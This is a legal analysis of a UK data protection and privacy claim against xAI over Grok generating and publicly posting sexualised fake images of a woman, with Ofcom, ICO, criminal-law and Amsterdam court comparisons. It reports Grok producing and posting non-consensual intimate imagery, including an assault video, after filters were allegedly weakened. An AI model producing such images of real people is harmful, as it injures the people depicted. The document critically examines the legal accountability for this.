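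The user has the least influence when Grok posts the picture. *Why Musk is culpable in Grok's undressing fiasco*, published by Tech Policy Press, says that other image generators generally do not post pictures automatically. X, which runs the network where the pictures appeared, is the main alternative to xAI as controller of the data at this step. But X's involvement would not clear xAI, because the two could be joint controllers, and Asato says that xAI admits it controls the account.

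### The Russmedia judgment

In December 2025 the EU court decided a case that resembles Asato's in several ways. An unknown person had posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace website owned by the company Russmedia. The advertisement falsely said that a woman was offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

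The court decided that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, together with whoever had posted it. Russmedia had not written the advertisement, but it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, its terms gave it wide rights to reuse them, and it had set up the system that presented them to the public. The court said that, as a controller, a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before publishing them, and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse to publish unless the person described has explicitly consented or another exception applies.

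*Russmedia* directly answers the argument about prompts. Russmedia's marketplace displayed an advertisement that someone else had written and illustrated. xAI did more, because its software made the picture and then posted it under Grok's name.

*Russmedia* was decided after Brexit, however, so an English judge can decline to follow it. A judge would have reason to hesitate, because checking who appears in every advertisement before publication would be a heavy burden on an ordinary website. Asato needs only the ruling's narrower point that a company can be a controller of content whose subject a user chose, and *Google Spain* and *Fashion ID* already largely support it. *Russmedia* is most useful to her as evidence that the EU court still stands by those decisions.

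### Users and the household exemption

The UK GDPR does not apply to an individual who processes data in the course of a "purely personal or household activity". Someone who keeps friends' birthdays in a phone, for instance, has no duties as a controller. xAI might argue that the same applies to a person who plays with an image generator, and that the UK GDPR therefore does not cover the images.

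The exemption would probably not protect the users themselves. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer put details about her colleagues on a personal website. The EU court refused to treat this as a private activity because anyone on the internet could read it. Anyone on the internet can also see a picture in a public reply on X. A user who asked for a picture in the Grok app and never shared it would have a better argument for the exemption.

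Even when the exemption protects a user, it does not protect xAI. Under the GDPR's introductory text, the law still applies to those who "provide the means" for personal or household processing. For example, a company that stores family photographs must keep them secure, although the family has no such duty. If the court accepted that some users were exempt, xAI might be the only remaining controller for their pictures.

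### What Articles 5, 6, 9 and 21 require

If xAI was a controller, Asato still has to show that it broke data protection rules. Press reports list the articles she relies on but do not match each one to particular facts, so some of the links between articles and facts below are inferences from what she alleges.

Under the general principles in Article 5, a controller must process data lawfully, fairly and transparently, use no more of it than its purpose requires, and keep it accurate. Fairness is probably the easiest principle for Asato to rely on. People who appear on television or post a photograph expect to be looked at and perhaps mocked, but they don't expect a company's software to produce public images of them undressed. Accuracy is less straightforward, because xAI will say that the pictures, though false, were never presented as true, and a court might decide that the principle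 is meant for records and not for obvious inventions.

The claim also invokes section 66E of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, according to JURIST. Processing that breaks another law can be unlawful under Article 5, so a criminal offence might help to prove a breach. But the offence of creating an intimate image without consent only took effect in February 2026. Users made most of the reported pictures of Asato in January, so section 66E can hardly have made them unlawful at the time.

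Article 5 also requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies. This helps a claimant whose lawyers know little about how Grok works, because she can ask xAI to produce the assessments and records that a careful company would have made before releasing the feature.

Under Article 6, a controller needs one of several legal grounds for each use of data. One is consent, which Asato did not give. xAI would most likely have to rely on "legitimate interests", which means that it must have a legitimate purpose, the processing must be necessary for that purpose, and the person's own interests must not outweigh it. Offering an image generator is a legitimate business, but it is much harder to explain why that business needs to make images of real women in underwear without asking them. In mid-January xAI said that it had blocked users from generating images of people in revealing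 clothing "where it's illegal", and Grok continued to operate.

The regulator and law firms apply the same rule to training. Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* advises that companies need a lawful basis, transparency and robust safeguards both to train models on personal data and to use it to generate images. Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, reports that the ICO repeated these demands to developers in October. The ICO also told them to let people exercise their rights and to show that their safeguards materially reduce risk.

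xAI may be able to say that the whole industry has trouble with this. In the ICO's view, current training practices still make it hard for developers to comply with UK law, and it has raised the problem with the government, according to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. Difficulty is not a legal defence, but it might make a judge reluctant to condemn xAI's training in a case where the pictures themselves offer a simpler basis for liability.

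Article 9 gives extra protection to sensitive information, including data "concerning" a person's sex life and data "revealing" political opinions. A controller may not process it unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The difference in wording may matter, because a fake picture of Asato with a swastika does not reveal her opinions, while an invented sexual scene can fairly be said to concern her sex life even though it reveals nothing about it. The court in *Russmedia* treated a false claim that a woman sold sex as sensitive data, which supports this reading.

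The video is the most likely of the reported images to fall under Article 9, because it depicts a sexual assault on an identifiable woman. A bikini picture is more doubtful because swimwear alone reveals nothing about a person's sex life, so Asato would have to rely on the sexual purpose of the request or on details such as the pose. If Article 9 applies, xAI cannot rely on legitimate interests alone. The exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves does not cover the invented scene, because Asato made only the interview public.

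English judges have little guidance on how Article 9 applies to generative AI. Jameson's *Mind the gap* compares what UK and EU regulators expect of AI developers and finds that they broadly agree but treat sensitive data differently. That difference gives an English judge another reason to be careful with European material on Article 9.

Article 21 lets people object to processing that a controller bases on legitimate interests. The controller must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. Asato could rely on her post of 12 January and the reports to X as objections. An objection needs no special form, but it must reach the controller. xAI could argue that a public post addressed to nobody in particular, or a complaint to a sister company, was not an objection to xAI. That would be harder to argue about a lawyer's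 letter, so Article 21 is most useful to her for anything xAI did with her data after her lawyers wrote, including leaving pictures online.

### Data protection by design

Article 25 comes closest to a legal duty about how to build a model. It requires a controller to put appropriate safeguards into its system, both when it decides how the processing will work and during the processing. Which safeguards are appropriate depends on the available technology, the cost, the purpose of the processing and the risks to people.

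Most of Asato's complaints about Grok's design are relevant here, including the alleged weakening of the filters and the permissive system prompt. If she proves that xAI made these choices, it made them before any user mentioned her, so it cannot answer by saying that users wrote the prompts. A designer has to plan for the harmful requests that users are likely to make.

The article does not require perfect safeguards, and xAI could even use Grok's failures after the January restrictions to argue that no filter catches everything. Asato would reply that most of the January requests were simple and repetitive. A judge would want engineers' evidence on which checks were available in December 2025, what they cost and how many of these pictures they would have stopped. Other companies' practices would also be relevant.

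Article 25 also says that by default a system must not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people "without the individual's intervention". The rule is aimed at things like social media profiles that are public unless their owner changes a setting. Grok posted pictures of Asato where anyone could see them, and she did nothing to bring this about. The rule's purpose is to protect the person whose data it is, in this case Asato, though xAI might argue that the "individual" is the user who asked for the picture. If the "individual" is Asato, xAI could have avoided much of the problem by sending pictures privately to the person who requested them.

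But Article 25 binds controllers, not manufacturers as such. The GDPR's introductory text says only that product makers should be "encouraged" to take data protection into account. If xAI had published an image model for people to download, a stranger could have used it on a home computer to make a picture of Asato. xAI would still have been the controller for its own training, but it would have had no part in processing her photograph and probably no duty under Article 25 for that picture. Asato's lawyers say the case is about design, but under Article 25 xAI is responsible for the design only because it also runs the service.

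### The reach of UK law over an American company

X.AI LLC is an American company, and its computers may have done all the processing outside the UK. Article 3 of the UK GDPR covers foreign companies in two main situations. The first is where the processing takes place in the context of the activities of a UK office or similar establishment, wherever the computers are. In *Google Spain*, an office in Madrid that sold advertising was enough to bring the American search engine within Spanish law. The second is where a company has no UK establishment but processes the data of people in the UK in connection with offering them goods or services or monitoring their behaviour.

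Asato was in the UK and used X, which offered Grok to her and everyone else. She can therefore reasonably argue that the processing related to a service offered to people like her. A woman who had never used X or Grok would find this slightly harder to argue, because nobody had offered her the service, and she might have to rely on a UK establishment instead.

English courts have read these rules broadly. In *Soriano v Forensic News* (2021), the Court of Appeal allowed a businessman to pursue a data protection claim against an American news website with only a handful of British subscribers. In 2025 the Upper Tribunal decided that the UK GDPR covered Clearview AI, an American company that had collected photographs of faces from the internet for foreign police forces to search. The tribunal thought that Clearview's processing was sufficiently related to its customers' monitoring of people,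 even though Clearview did not monitor anyone itself. Grok's connection with the UK is much more obvious, since people here could use it directly.

Training is the exception, because xAI may have trained its models in the United States before offering them to anybody in the UK. It could argue that training was a separate operation with a weaker connection to the UK. Asato would say that xAI trained the models to offer them everywhere, including the UK. Press accounts of the defence do not mention an argument about territory, so xAI may not be making one.

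### The regulator's investigation

On 7 January the ICO urgently asked X and xAI for information about Grok. On 3 February it opened formal investigations into X.AI LLC, the defendant in Asato's case, and X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company that operates X in Europe. The ICO is examining the legal grounds for processing personal data, the technical design choices and the safeguards in both the development and deployment of Grok. It is also examining how people's data was used to make sexualised images. Asato has put largely the same issues before the High Court.

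The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In February the ICO said it had not reached a view on whether either company had broken the law, and would consider their responses before making a final decision.

The investigation was still under way in October, according to Stan. That month the ICO announced that ten developers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had changed or promised to change how they handle personal data. The ICO had chosen them and xAI for a supervision programme in 2025, but it had paused its routine supervision of xAI because of the investigation. xAI's absence from the list therefore does not show that it refused to cooperate.

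Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said in the same announcement that an AI agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". He was talking about software that acts by itself over many steps, but the regulator would presumably say the same about a bot that writes its own image descriptions and posts the results.

An ICO decision against xAI would not bind the High Court, and the ICO cannot order the company to compensate Asato. But ICO investigators can demand documents from xAI that Asato's lawyers do not yet have, and a published decision could help the lawyers work out what to request at the disclosure stage. If the ICO cleared xAI, the company would cite that decision to the judge.

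### What damage Asato must show

Compensation under Article 82 covers "material or non-material damage". The Data Protection Act adds that non-material damage includes distress, so Asato can claim without having lost money, but she does have to show that she suffered harm. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a case under the previous Act about secret tracking of iPhone users, the Supreme Court refused to award compensation for loss of control of data alone. In February the ICO described losing control of personal data as a cause of serious harm, but Asato still has to show that it caused her distress.

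For several years judges also threw out many small data protection claims because the harm was too trivial. The Court of Appeal rejected a minimum level of harm in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025). Paymaster, which ran a pension scheme for Sussex Police, had posted the annual statements of hundreds of current and former officers to old addresses. The High Court allowed only 14 claims to continue, because the other officers could not show that anybody had opened their letters. The Court of Appeal held that Paymaster could have broken the law by misaddressing the letters even if nobody read them. Officers could seek compensation for fear that someone would misuse their details, provided that the fear was well founded and not purely hypothetical. The court also considered EU judgments from after Brexit and saw no good reason to depart from them, which is encouraging for Asato's use of *Russmedia*.

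A High Court judge must follow *Farley* unless the Supreme Court departs from it, but Asato's claim depends on it far less than the officers' claims did. Strangers saw the pictures of her, and a judge is unlikely to doubt that a video of men preparing to assault her was distressing. The ruling could matter more for the milder images. For example, a data protection claim over the kitchen caricature could succeed if xAI broke the rules and the picture upset her. The compensation would probably be small, and the court can still stop a claim that is too minor to justify the time spent on it.

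She must also connect her distress to a particular breach, which is simple for the posting of the video but difficult for the training of the model. If a user made a picture with Grok and other people then copied it, the court would have to decide how much of her distress came from xAI's processing and how much from what others did later.

Once Asato has proved a breach and the damage it caused, xAI can escape liability under Article 82 only by proving that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The argument about users' prompts could therefore help xAI only if it showed that users were solely, not just mostly, responsible. xAI would have to explain how that could be true of a picture that its own software made and posted.

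## How UK law treats the user, the host and the maker of the tool

A company that only stored material for its users may not have to pay damages, even if it broke privacy or data protection law. Lawyers call this the hosting exemption, and websites in the UK have relied on it since 2002. Claims Journal's report on xAI's defence does not mention the exemption, and no other press account says whether xAI pleads it. But Asato says the company claims to be a "neutral bystander", which roughly describes a host.

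UK law on harmful material online mostly deals with the person who posts it and the company that stores it. In January Peykova noted that this left a gap in how the law treats people who design and develop AI tools, and Parliament has since created a criminal offence that covers some of them. X is clearly the host of Grok's posts. xAI is harder to place because it built the tool, runs it and, according to Asato, controls the account that posted the pictures.

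### The conditions of the hosting exemption

The exemption is in regulation 19 of the Electronic Commerce Regulations 2002. It comes from an EU directive, and the UK kept it after Brexit. A company can rely on it if:

- it provides an "information society service", which broadly means an online service that people use at their own request and that somebody normally pays for;
- the service "consists of the storage of information provided by a recipient of the service", in other words by a user;
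- its liability would result from that storage;
- it did not know that the material was unlawful and, in a claim for damages, did not know of facts that made this apparent, or else it acted "expeditiously" to remove the material once it knew;
- the user was not acting under its authority or control.

X and Grok are both online services of this kind, since income from advertising counts as payment. Courts accept that a host can do other things besides storing content, and social networks and marketplaces have used the exemption. But xAI would first have difficulty showing that it stores the posts, because X stores and displays them. xAI made pictures in response to requests and posted them.

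Asato's claim is also largely about what happened before anyone stored a picture. A blogging service that hosts a defamatory post can be at fault only for leaving it available. xAI's alleged wrongs include altering Asato's photograph and publishing the result, neither of which is storage in any ordinary sense. Even if xAI met every other condition, the exemption would probably cover only the time the pictures spent online afterwards.

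The exemption also covers only financial remedies and criminal penalties. A court can still order a host to stop or prevent a wrong, so xAI could not use regulation 19 to block the compliance order that Asato wants.

### Whether the user provided the picture

xAI would also have to show that a picture Grok generated is "information provided by a recipient of the service". Its best argument is one that its owner has already made in public. In early January X's Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", according to a BBC report quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*. Musk posted nearly the same words, and Tech Brew reported that xAI's complaint against Terry Harwood opens with a screenshot of his post. If prompting is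 the same as uploading, the user provided the picture and xAI merely processed it, much as a video site converts a file into another format.

However, the warning is about how X and xAI will punish users, and they can punish someone for requesting a picture that person did not provide. Also, a converted video shows what the original showed, but a user of Grok may provide just a few words and perhaps a photograph of Asato in her ordinary clothes, neither of which is the picture she is complaining about.

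Two EU judgments from before Brexit, which the High Court must normally follow, further weaken xAI's position. In *Google France* (2010), advertisers had bought other companies' trade marks as search terms. The EU court decided that Google could use the exemption for their adverts only if its role was neutral, and that any part it played in drafting the adverts would be relevant. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the same court said that eBay was not neutral about offers it had helped sellers present or promote. If xAI's software rewrote users' requests, chose what to add and drew the result, it did far more than Google or eBay.

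There could be exceptions. If a user uploaded a finished fake and asked Grok to brighten it, a judge might reasonably say the user provided the picture. Press reports do not suggest that the pictures of Asato were made this way.

X could satisfy this condition more easily, but its argument would be awkward for xAI. From X's point of view, the @grok account was the user who posted each picture. If xAI controls that account, then xAI is the "recipient of the service" who provided the information, and X, which stored it, can claim the exemption. The two businesses have the same owner, and neither would want a judge to hear both arguments in the same case.

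X would also have to show that xAI was not acting under its authority or control. Common ownership does not settle this, since one sister company may have no power over the other. The evidence would have to cover how the two businesses ran the @grok account together and who could switch off its image replies.

### What X did about the complaints

A host that hears about unlawful material has to act quickly or lose its protection. Under the Regulations, courts must consider whether a complaint gave the sender's name and address, the location of the material and an explanation of why it was unlawful. A vague protest may not be enough. In her post of 12 January, for example, Asato said publicly that she had not consented but did not direct X to particular pictures.

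The later complaints were more specific. Her side says that 21 posts were reported to X in February and that X refused in March to take them down. X later removed two videos, but six posts were still online in July.

X could argue that it considered the reports and honestly disagreed that the posts were unlawful. English judges have accepted that a host need not believe every complaint it receives. This argument would be fair for a caricature or a picture with a political symbol, which may well be lawful, but weak for the video of an assault, if X refused to remove it, because it takes little legal analysis to see what is wrong with that video. The Regulations set no deadline, but a host that refuses to remove a video in March and removes it later has hardly acted expeditiously.

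According to Computer Weekly, Ravi Naik said in June that AWO had already got the images removed, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. He may have meant a smaller group of images, or the lawyers may have missed some posts, or some may have reappeared. The six posts may be among those xAI says in its defence that it allowed to stay up, but no report has confirmed that they are the same posts.

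If the two videos and the six remaining posts were all among the 21, another 13 must have disappeared or been removed, but the figures do not show when. The dates would affect both the exemption and Asato's damages, since a picture that stays online for five months can reach many more people than one that X takes down in a day.

xAI might argue that these delays were X's and not its own. That would be more convincing if xAI had no way to remove the pictures. But an account holder on X can ordinarily delete its own posts, and xAI's defence says that the company itself removed some of them.

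### Whether the exemption covers data protection claims

The Regulations do not apply to "questions relating to information society services covered by" data protection law. Read literally, those words might stop any company from using the hosting exemption as a defence to a data protection claim.

The leading UK decision interprets them more narrowly. In *CG v Facebook Ireland* (2016), a man who had been imprisoned for sexual offences sued Facebook in Northern Ireland over pages that identified him and discussed where he lived. He brought the same two claims as Asato. The Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland decided that Facebook could use the exemption against both. It reasoned that the rules on hosts, not data protection law, determine whether a host has to pay damages. The court also said that a complaint need not use the correct legal label if its substance makes the illegality apparent.

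A High Court judge in London does not have to follow a Northern Irish court but would take its reasoning seriously. The text of the UK GDPR would also support xAI, because Article 2 preserves the rules on hosting. However, the EU court said in *Russmedia* that a marketplace responsible as a controller could not use the hosting exemption to avoid its data protection duties.

An English judge would probably follow *CG*, but that would do little for xAI. The exemption in that case concerned Facebook's storage of pages that other people had written, and it cannot help a company whose alleged breach is making the picture.

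The American rule in Section 230, which is often broader, does not apply in an English court.

### What the Online Safety Act requires of X

The hosting exemption gives a company a reason to react to complaints but does not oblige it to look for unlawful material. The Online Safety Act 2023 goes further. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a service like X must assess how likely its users are to encounter illegal content, then take proportionate steps to prevent them from encountering the most serious kinds, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. It must also minimise how long such material stays online, remove it swiftly once it learns of it, and give people an easy way to report it.

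X also had to update its risk assessment before making any significant change to its service, as Ofcom (2026) explained when it began investigating the company. Letting every user edit strangers' photographs looks like such a change. Ofcom can therefore ask what X predicted in December, before anyone complained, while a dispute about the hosting exemption would focus on how X responded to complaints.

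The law firm Katten's note *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the Act regulates a harmful AI image that a user shares in the same way as one that a person made. Under the Act, content counts as a user's if it comes from software that the user applied, and a bot can itself count as a user if the service provider does not control it. Either rule could cover Grok's replies. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, concluded that Grok on X is "clearly in scope".

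xAI might cite this as support for the hosting exemption, since it makes Grok's pictures look like users' content. But Parliament used the broad definition to give platforms duties over AI posts. It would be odd if the same definition freed the developer from liability under a different law.

The Act applies differently to Grok's separate app and website. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Act does not cover a chatbot if its users cannot interact with each other, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot produce pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, much of what the chatbot generates falls outside it. A picture made in a private conversation without a web search is generally covered only if it is pornographic, in which case the company must check users' ages.

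Suppose two people ask Grok for the same picture of Asato in a bikini, one through a public post on X and the other in the Grok app. X has duties about the first picture if it is illegal, but no company has an equivalent duty about the second until somebody shares it.

Ofcom said this prevented it from investigating the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It was considering only whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography. It said any wider powers were a matter for government and Parliament. The technology secretary had said the government would look at how to regulate chatbots.

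Later in February, ministers said they would use the Crime and Policing Bill to apply the illegal content duties to all chatbots. The summaries of the resulting Act by Slaughter and May and Computer Weekly mention the new offence for toolmakers but not this change, so it is unclear how much of it has become law. The change makes little difference to Asato, because the Online Safety Act already covered Grok's public replies on X in January, and that Act would not let her sue even if it covered every chatbot.

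Parliament left enforcement of the Online Safety Act to Ofcom. When a statute creates a duty and appoints a regulator to enforce it, English judges usually infer that individuals cannot sue over a breach unless the statute says they can. Article 82 of the UK GDPR says they can, but the Online Safety Act has no equivalent for victims. Ofcom also does not decide individual disputes. It told the public in January that it does not instruct platforms to remove specific posts or accounts, so Asato could not have obtained an order from Ofcom to delete the pictures.

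### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. X replied by the deadline, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, about a day after users began making pictures of Asato. On 15 January, Ofcom welcomed X's announcement of new restrictions on Grok but said it still wanted to find out what had gone wrong.

Ofcom's investigation covers the spread of the pictures, not their creation. Simmons & Simmons pointed out that in mid-January creating a fake intimate image of an adult was not yet a criminal offence, nor one of the priority offences that platforms had to guard against. Sharing such an image was both. Ofcom is therefore examining X's precautions against illegal posts, how quickly it removed them and whether it paid proper attention to people's privacy.

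Ofcom has made slow progress. It sent X legally binding requests for information in January and expected the work to take months. *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, Ofcom's reply to a freedom of information request, confirmed that neither X nor xAI had received a notice of contravention, which formally records a suspected or proven breach.

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the investigation. It had discovered that accounts that had not completed an age check could sometimes open pornography on X. This problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful material, without making any finding, and said it would focus on illegal content. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reported that Ofcom will also look at X's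 systems for handling complaints, the subject most relevant to Asato's experience.

The October update did not accuse X of breaking the law. Before Ofcom can do so, it has to issue a provisional notice with its evidence and give X a chance to respond. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year. X has also promised Ofcom that it will review reported hate and terrorist material faster. The News International reported that X met its first targets but that Ofcom still had concerns about how X handled such content.

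If Ofcom finds a breach, it can require X to change its practices and can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site. Ofcom has said it is unlikely to seek blocking routinely because of the effect on free expression. Collecting a fine could also be difficult. Simmons & Simmons noted that another case in the American courts already challenges Ofcom's penalties against US-based companies.

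Asato would not receive any of the money. A decision against X might still help her lawyers by revealing how the two companies divided responsibility for Grok. But she has not sued X, and the decision would be about whether X's systems as a whole were good enough, which they could be even if X had mishandled one woman's complaints.

In September, Ofcom (2026) also warned technology companies across the industry that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

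### The offence of creating a fake intimate image

Section 66E of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 makes it a crime to intentionally create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, unless the creator reasonably believes they consented. Asking for such an image is a separate offence. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced both offences, which Ofcom said would take effect on 6 February 2026.

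Courts cannot convict people for something that was not a crime when they did it. A user who made a picture of Asato in January therefore did not commit the creation offence, however explicit the picture was.

It was already a crime to share an intimate image without consent, including a fake one, but that offence is hard to apply to Grok. Sharing means giving or showing the image to someone or making it available to them. On X, the user only asked for the picture, and the @grok account posted it. X did not share it either, because the law expressly excludes a provider of the internet service through which somebody shares an image, as Peykova noted. The only remaining candidate is xAI, and a prosecutor would have to prove that it shared the picture intentionally, although it may be that nobody at the company saw it.

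A prosecutor could reasonably argue that the user who typed the request shared the picture through Grok, just as a person who schedules a post is responsible for it when it appears. But the user, whom most people would blame first, could argue that he had not shared an intimate image or done anything else that was a crime in January. Anyone who reposted a picture from their own account clearly shared it.

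These offences also apply only to intimate images, which roughly means images that show someone in a sexual act, or with intimate parts of the body exposed or covered only by underwear. The pictures of Asato with political symbols don't meet that definition, and the bikini pictures may not. Even the assault video might not qualify. It reportedly contains no nudity and shows men preparing for an assault, so a defence lawyer could argue that it stops before any sexual act. A prosecutor would answer that men pulling up a drugged woman's clothing is sexual in itself.

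According to JURIST, Asato's claim invokes section 66E anyway. The section may help her more with future images than with past ones. If a user asks Grok to undress her in future, that request could be a crime, and her lawyers can argue that this should make a court more willing to order safeguards. The offence could also apply directly to any intimate picture that users made of her after 6 February, though press reports do not describe one.

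The separate offence of requesting an image may also help Asato. A lawyer could say that a user who types a request to Grok creates the picture with a tool, or that the user asks something else to create it. The user is guilty either way, so a criminal court may not need to choose. But the second description is close to Asato's case, in which users made the requests and xAI's system made the pictures. xAI can fairly reply that Parliament may have been thinking of a person who pays someone else to make a deepfake.

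Computer Weekly reported that the first conviction under the new creation offence came in June. The offender had uploaded pictures of women and a child to an AI service to put them in sexually explicit scenes. Monitoring software installed on his phone because of an earlier conviction led to his discovery. Most users have no such software, so this case is weak evidence of how easily the police could catch others.

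A conviction would give Asato some public vindication, and a criminal court can order an offender to compensate a victim. But the prosecutor would decide whether to bring the case, and the sentence would not change how Grok responds to other people.

### The offence of supplying a generator

Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, as Slaughter and May explained, companies and their officers commit an offence if they "make, adapt, supply or offer to supply" something "for use as" a generator of fake intimate images. The offence applies to conduct abroad, so an American company cannot avoid it by developing the tool in California. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

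In early June, Slaughter and May wrote that the Act would come into force on 29 June 2026. By July, Computer Weekly was saying that the Act had already criminalised supplying these tools. On either account, the offence came too late to cover the pictures from January. But because xAI supplies Grok every day, it could in principle commit the offence now without releasing anything new.

Whether the offence covers Grok depends on the words "for use as". An app advertised as a way to undress women is obviously a generator of fake intimate images. Grok also answers questions, writes software and draws harmless pictures, and most people who use it have no interest in making intimate images. Computer Weekly describes the offence as covering tools "specifically designed" to create fake sexualised images. If that summary is accurate, the offence excludes most general-purpose models.

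The older Fraud Act 2006 supports the same conclusion. It uses the same four verbs, "makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply", for articles connected with fraud, but the supplier must know that the article is designed or adapted for fraud, or intend someone to use it for fraud. A company that sells colour printers does not commit the offence just because some customers will forge documents. English courts also tend to read ambiguous criminal statutes in favour of the accused.

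The strongest argument for applying the offence to a general-purpose model rests on the word "adapt". If a developer removes a filter from an ordinary image model because it wants users to be able to undress real people, it has altered the model for a forbidden use, even if the model has many others. Asato alleges that xAI weakened its filters. xAI also offered a "spicy mode" for sexual material, but its rules limited that mode to imaginary adults, and the offence is about pictures of real ones. A prosecutor would need evidence that somebody at xAI wanted Grok to make such pictures, and carelessness would probably not be enough.

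This argument is a little stronger than it would have been in January, because xAI now knows from regulators, journalists and Asato's lawyers what users did with Grok. If xAI kept supplying a version after 29 June that readily undressed real people, a prosecutor could ask a jury to infer that the company meant Grok to do this. But a company can know about a misuse and fail to prevent it without having built its product for that purpose, and the prosecutor would have to prove that purpose beyond reasonable doubt.

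The new offence therefore seems likely to cover dedicated "nudification" apps but not Grok as xAI normally supplies it. Much of the gap that Peykova described in January remains for general-purpose models. The main ways to pursue the developer are still a civil claim like Asato's and the Information Commissioner's investigation.

### Duties, enforcers and remedies

| Actor | Duty | Who enforces it | What can follow |
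|---|---|---|---|
| User | Not to create or request a fake intimate image of an adult without consent (since 6 February 2026), and not to share one | Police and prosecutors | A conviction, and possibly an order to compensate the victim |
| User | Not to misuse private information | The victim, in a civil court | Damages and an order to stop, if the victim can identify the user |
| X, as host | To assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, remove it swiftly and handle complaints (Online Safety Act) | Ofcom | Required changes, a fine or a court order restricting the service, but no payment to the victim |
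| X, as host | To remove unlawful material quickly once it knows, or lose the hosting exemption | The victim, in a civil court | Damages if another law makes X liable; a court can order removal with or without the exemption |
| xAI, as toolmaker | Not to make, adapt or supply a generator of fake intimate images (expected start 29 June 2026) | Police and prosecutors | A fine for the company or prison for its officers, though the offence probably does not cover Grok |
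| xAI, as alleged publisher and controller | Not to misuse private information, and to process personal data lawfully, fairly and with safeguards | The victim, and the Information Commissioner for data protection | Damages or compensation and a compliance order for the victim; a fine from the Commissioner |

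## How courts and lawmakers abroad have answered the same question

More than two months before Asato sued, a judge in Amsterdam ordered xAI to stop letting Grok digitally undress people in the Netherlands. American courts, two German courts and several legislatures have also considered who is responsible for what a chatbot produces. None of these decisions binds the High Court, and most are provisional or procedural.

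### The Amsterdam order

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse, sued X.AI LLC and the two companies that run X in summary proceedings, in which a Dutch judge can make a provisional order without a full trial. The Amsterdam District Court gave its *Interim Judgement* (2026) on 26 March, two weeks after the hearing. Offlimits did not ask for damages. Dutch law lets a foundation sue to protect a group of people without naming them, so no victim had to come forward.

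Offlimits relied on the EU's GDPR for pictures of real people. For child sexual abuse material, it relied on the general Dutch law of civil wrongs, because the children may be invented, in which case nobody's personal data is involved.

The companies said that they shared Offlimits' aims and that Grok had had strict safeguards since 20 January against showing real people in revealing clothing. On 9 March their lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject" any suggestion that Grok still allowed intimate images without consent. That same day, Offlimits uploaded a photograph of a real person, and Grok made a sexualised video from it without checking for consent.

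The companies said they had repeated Offlimits' requests to Grok and that it had refused them. The judge still doubted that the safeguards worked, partly because xAI's position was inconsistent. xAI claimed that Grok could not produce child abuse material, but also that nobody could technically guarantee complete compliance.

The judge made these orders:

- xAI must not generate or distribute sexual images by undressing people who live in the Netherlands without their express consent.
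- xAI must not produce or distribute child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands.
- The companies that run X must not offer Grok on the platform while xAI is breaking these bans. For X's American company, only the ban on undressing people counts.
- Each company must confirm in writing how it has complied. A company that disobeys owes Offlimits €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

The order's ban on undressing legally protects only people who live in the Netherlands, so Asato could not enforce it. Offlimits (2026) argues that the order has worldwide effect because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives and so cannot exempt Dutch residents alone, which may be true in practice.

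The companies had ten working days from receiving the judgment to confirm their compliance, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026). No published account reports whether they did so, or whether any of them has paid a penalty or appealed.

### What the Dutch judge decided about users

xAI argued in Amsterdam that the user generates the picture and merely "uses Grok as a tool". It also said that a court should not penalise it for what malicious users do, as Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reported.

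The judge granted the bans "irrespective of whether the defendants are independently liable" for the images. The judge reasoned that a court can order a company to prevent a wrong even if the company is not liable for it, and that xAI was the right company to order because it controls what Grok can do. Jahangir writes that the court rejected the argument that liability lay with users, but the judge's reasoning was narrower.

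Asato can use this reasoning to support an order against xAI, but it does not help her get damages. English judges already make some similar orders, such as telling internet providers that did nothing wrong to block websites selling counterfeit goods. But the order Asato wants under section 167 of the Data Protection Act requires her to prove a breach of her rights, whereas in Amsterdam well-founded doubts about xAI's safeguards were enough.

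The judge also thought it sufficiently plausible that the companies were culpably contributing to a climate of online abuse. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, reads the ruling as requiring xAI and X to prevent unlawful output even though other people type the prompts. An English judge might find this reasoning persuasive but would hesitate to rely on a provisional view that a Dutch judge formed in two weeks.

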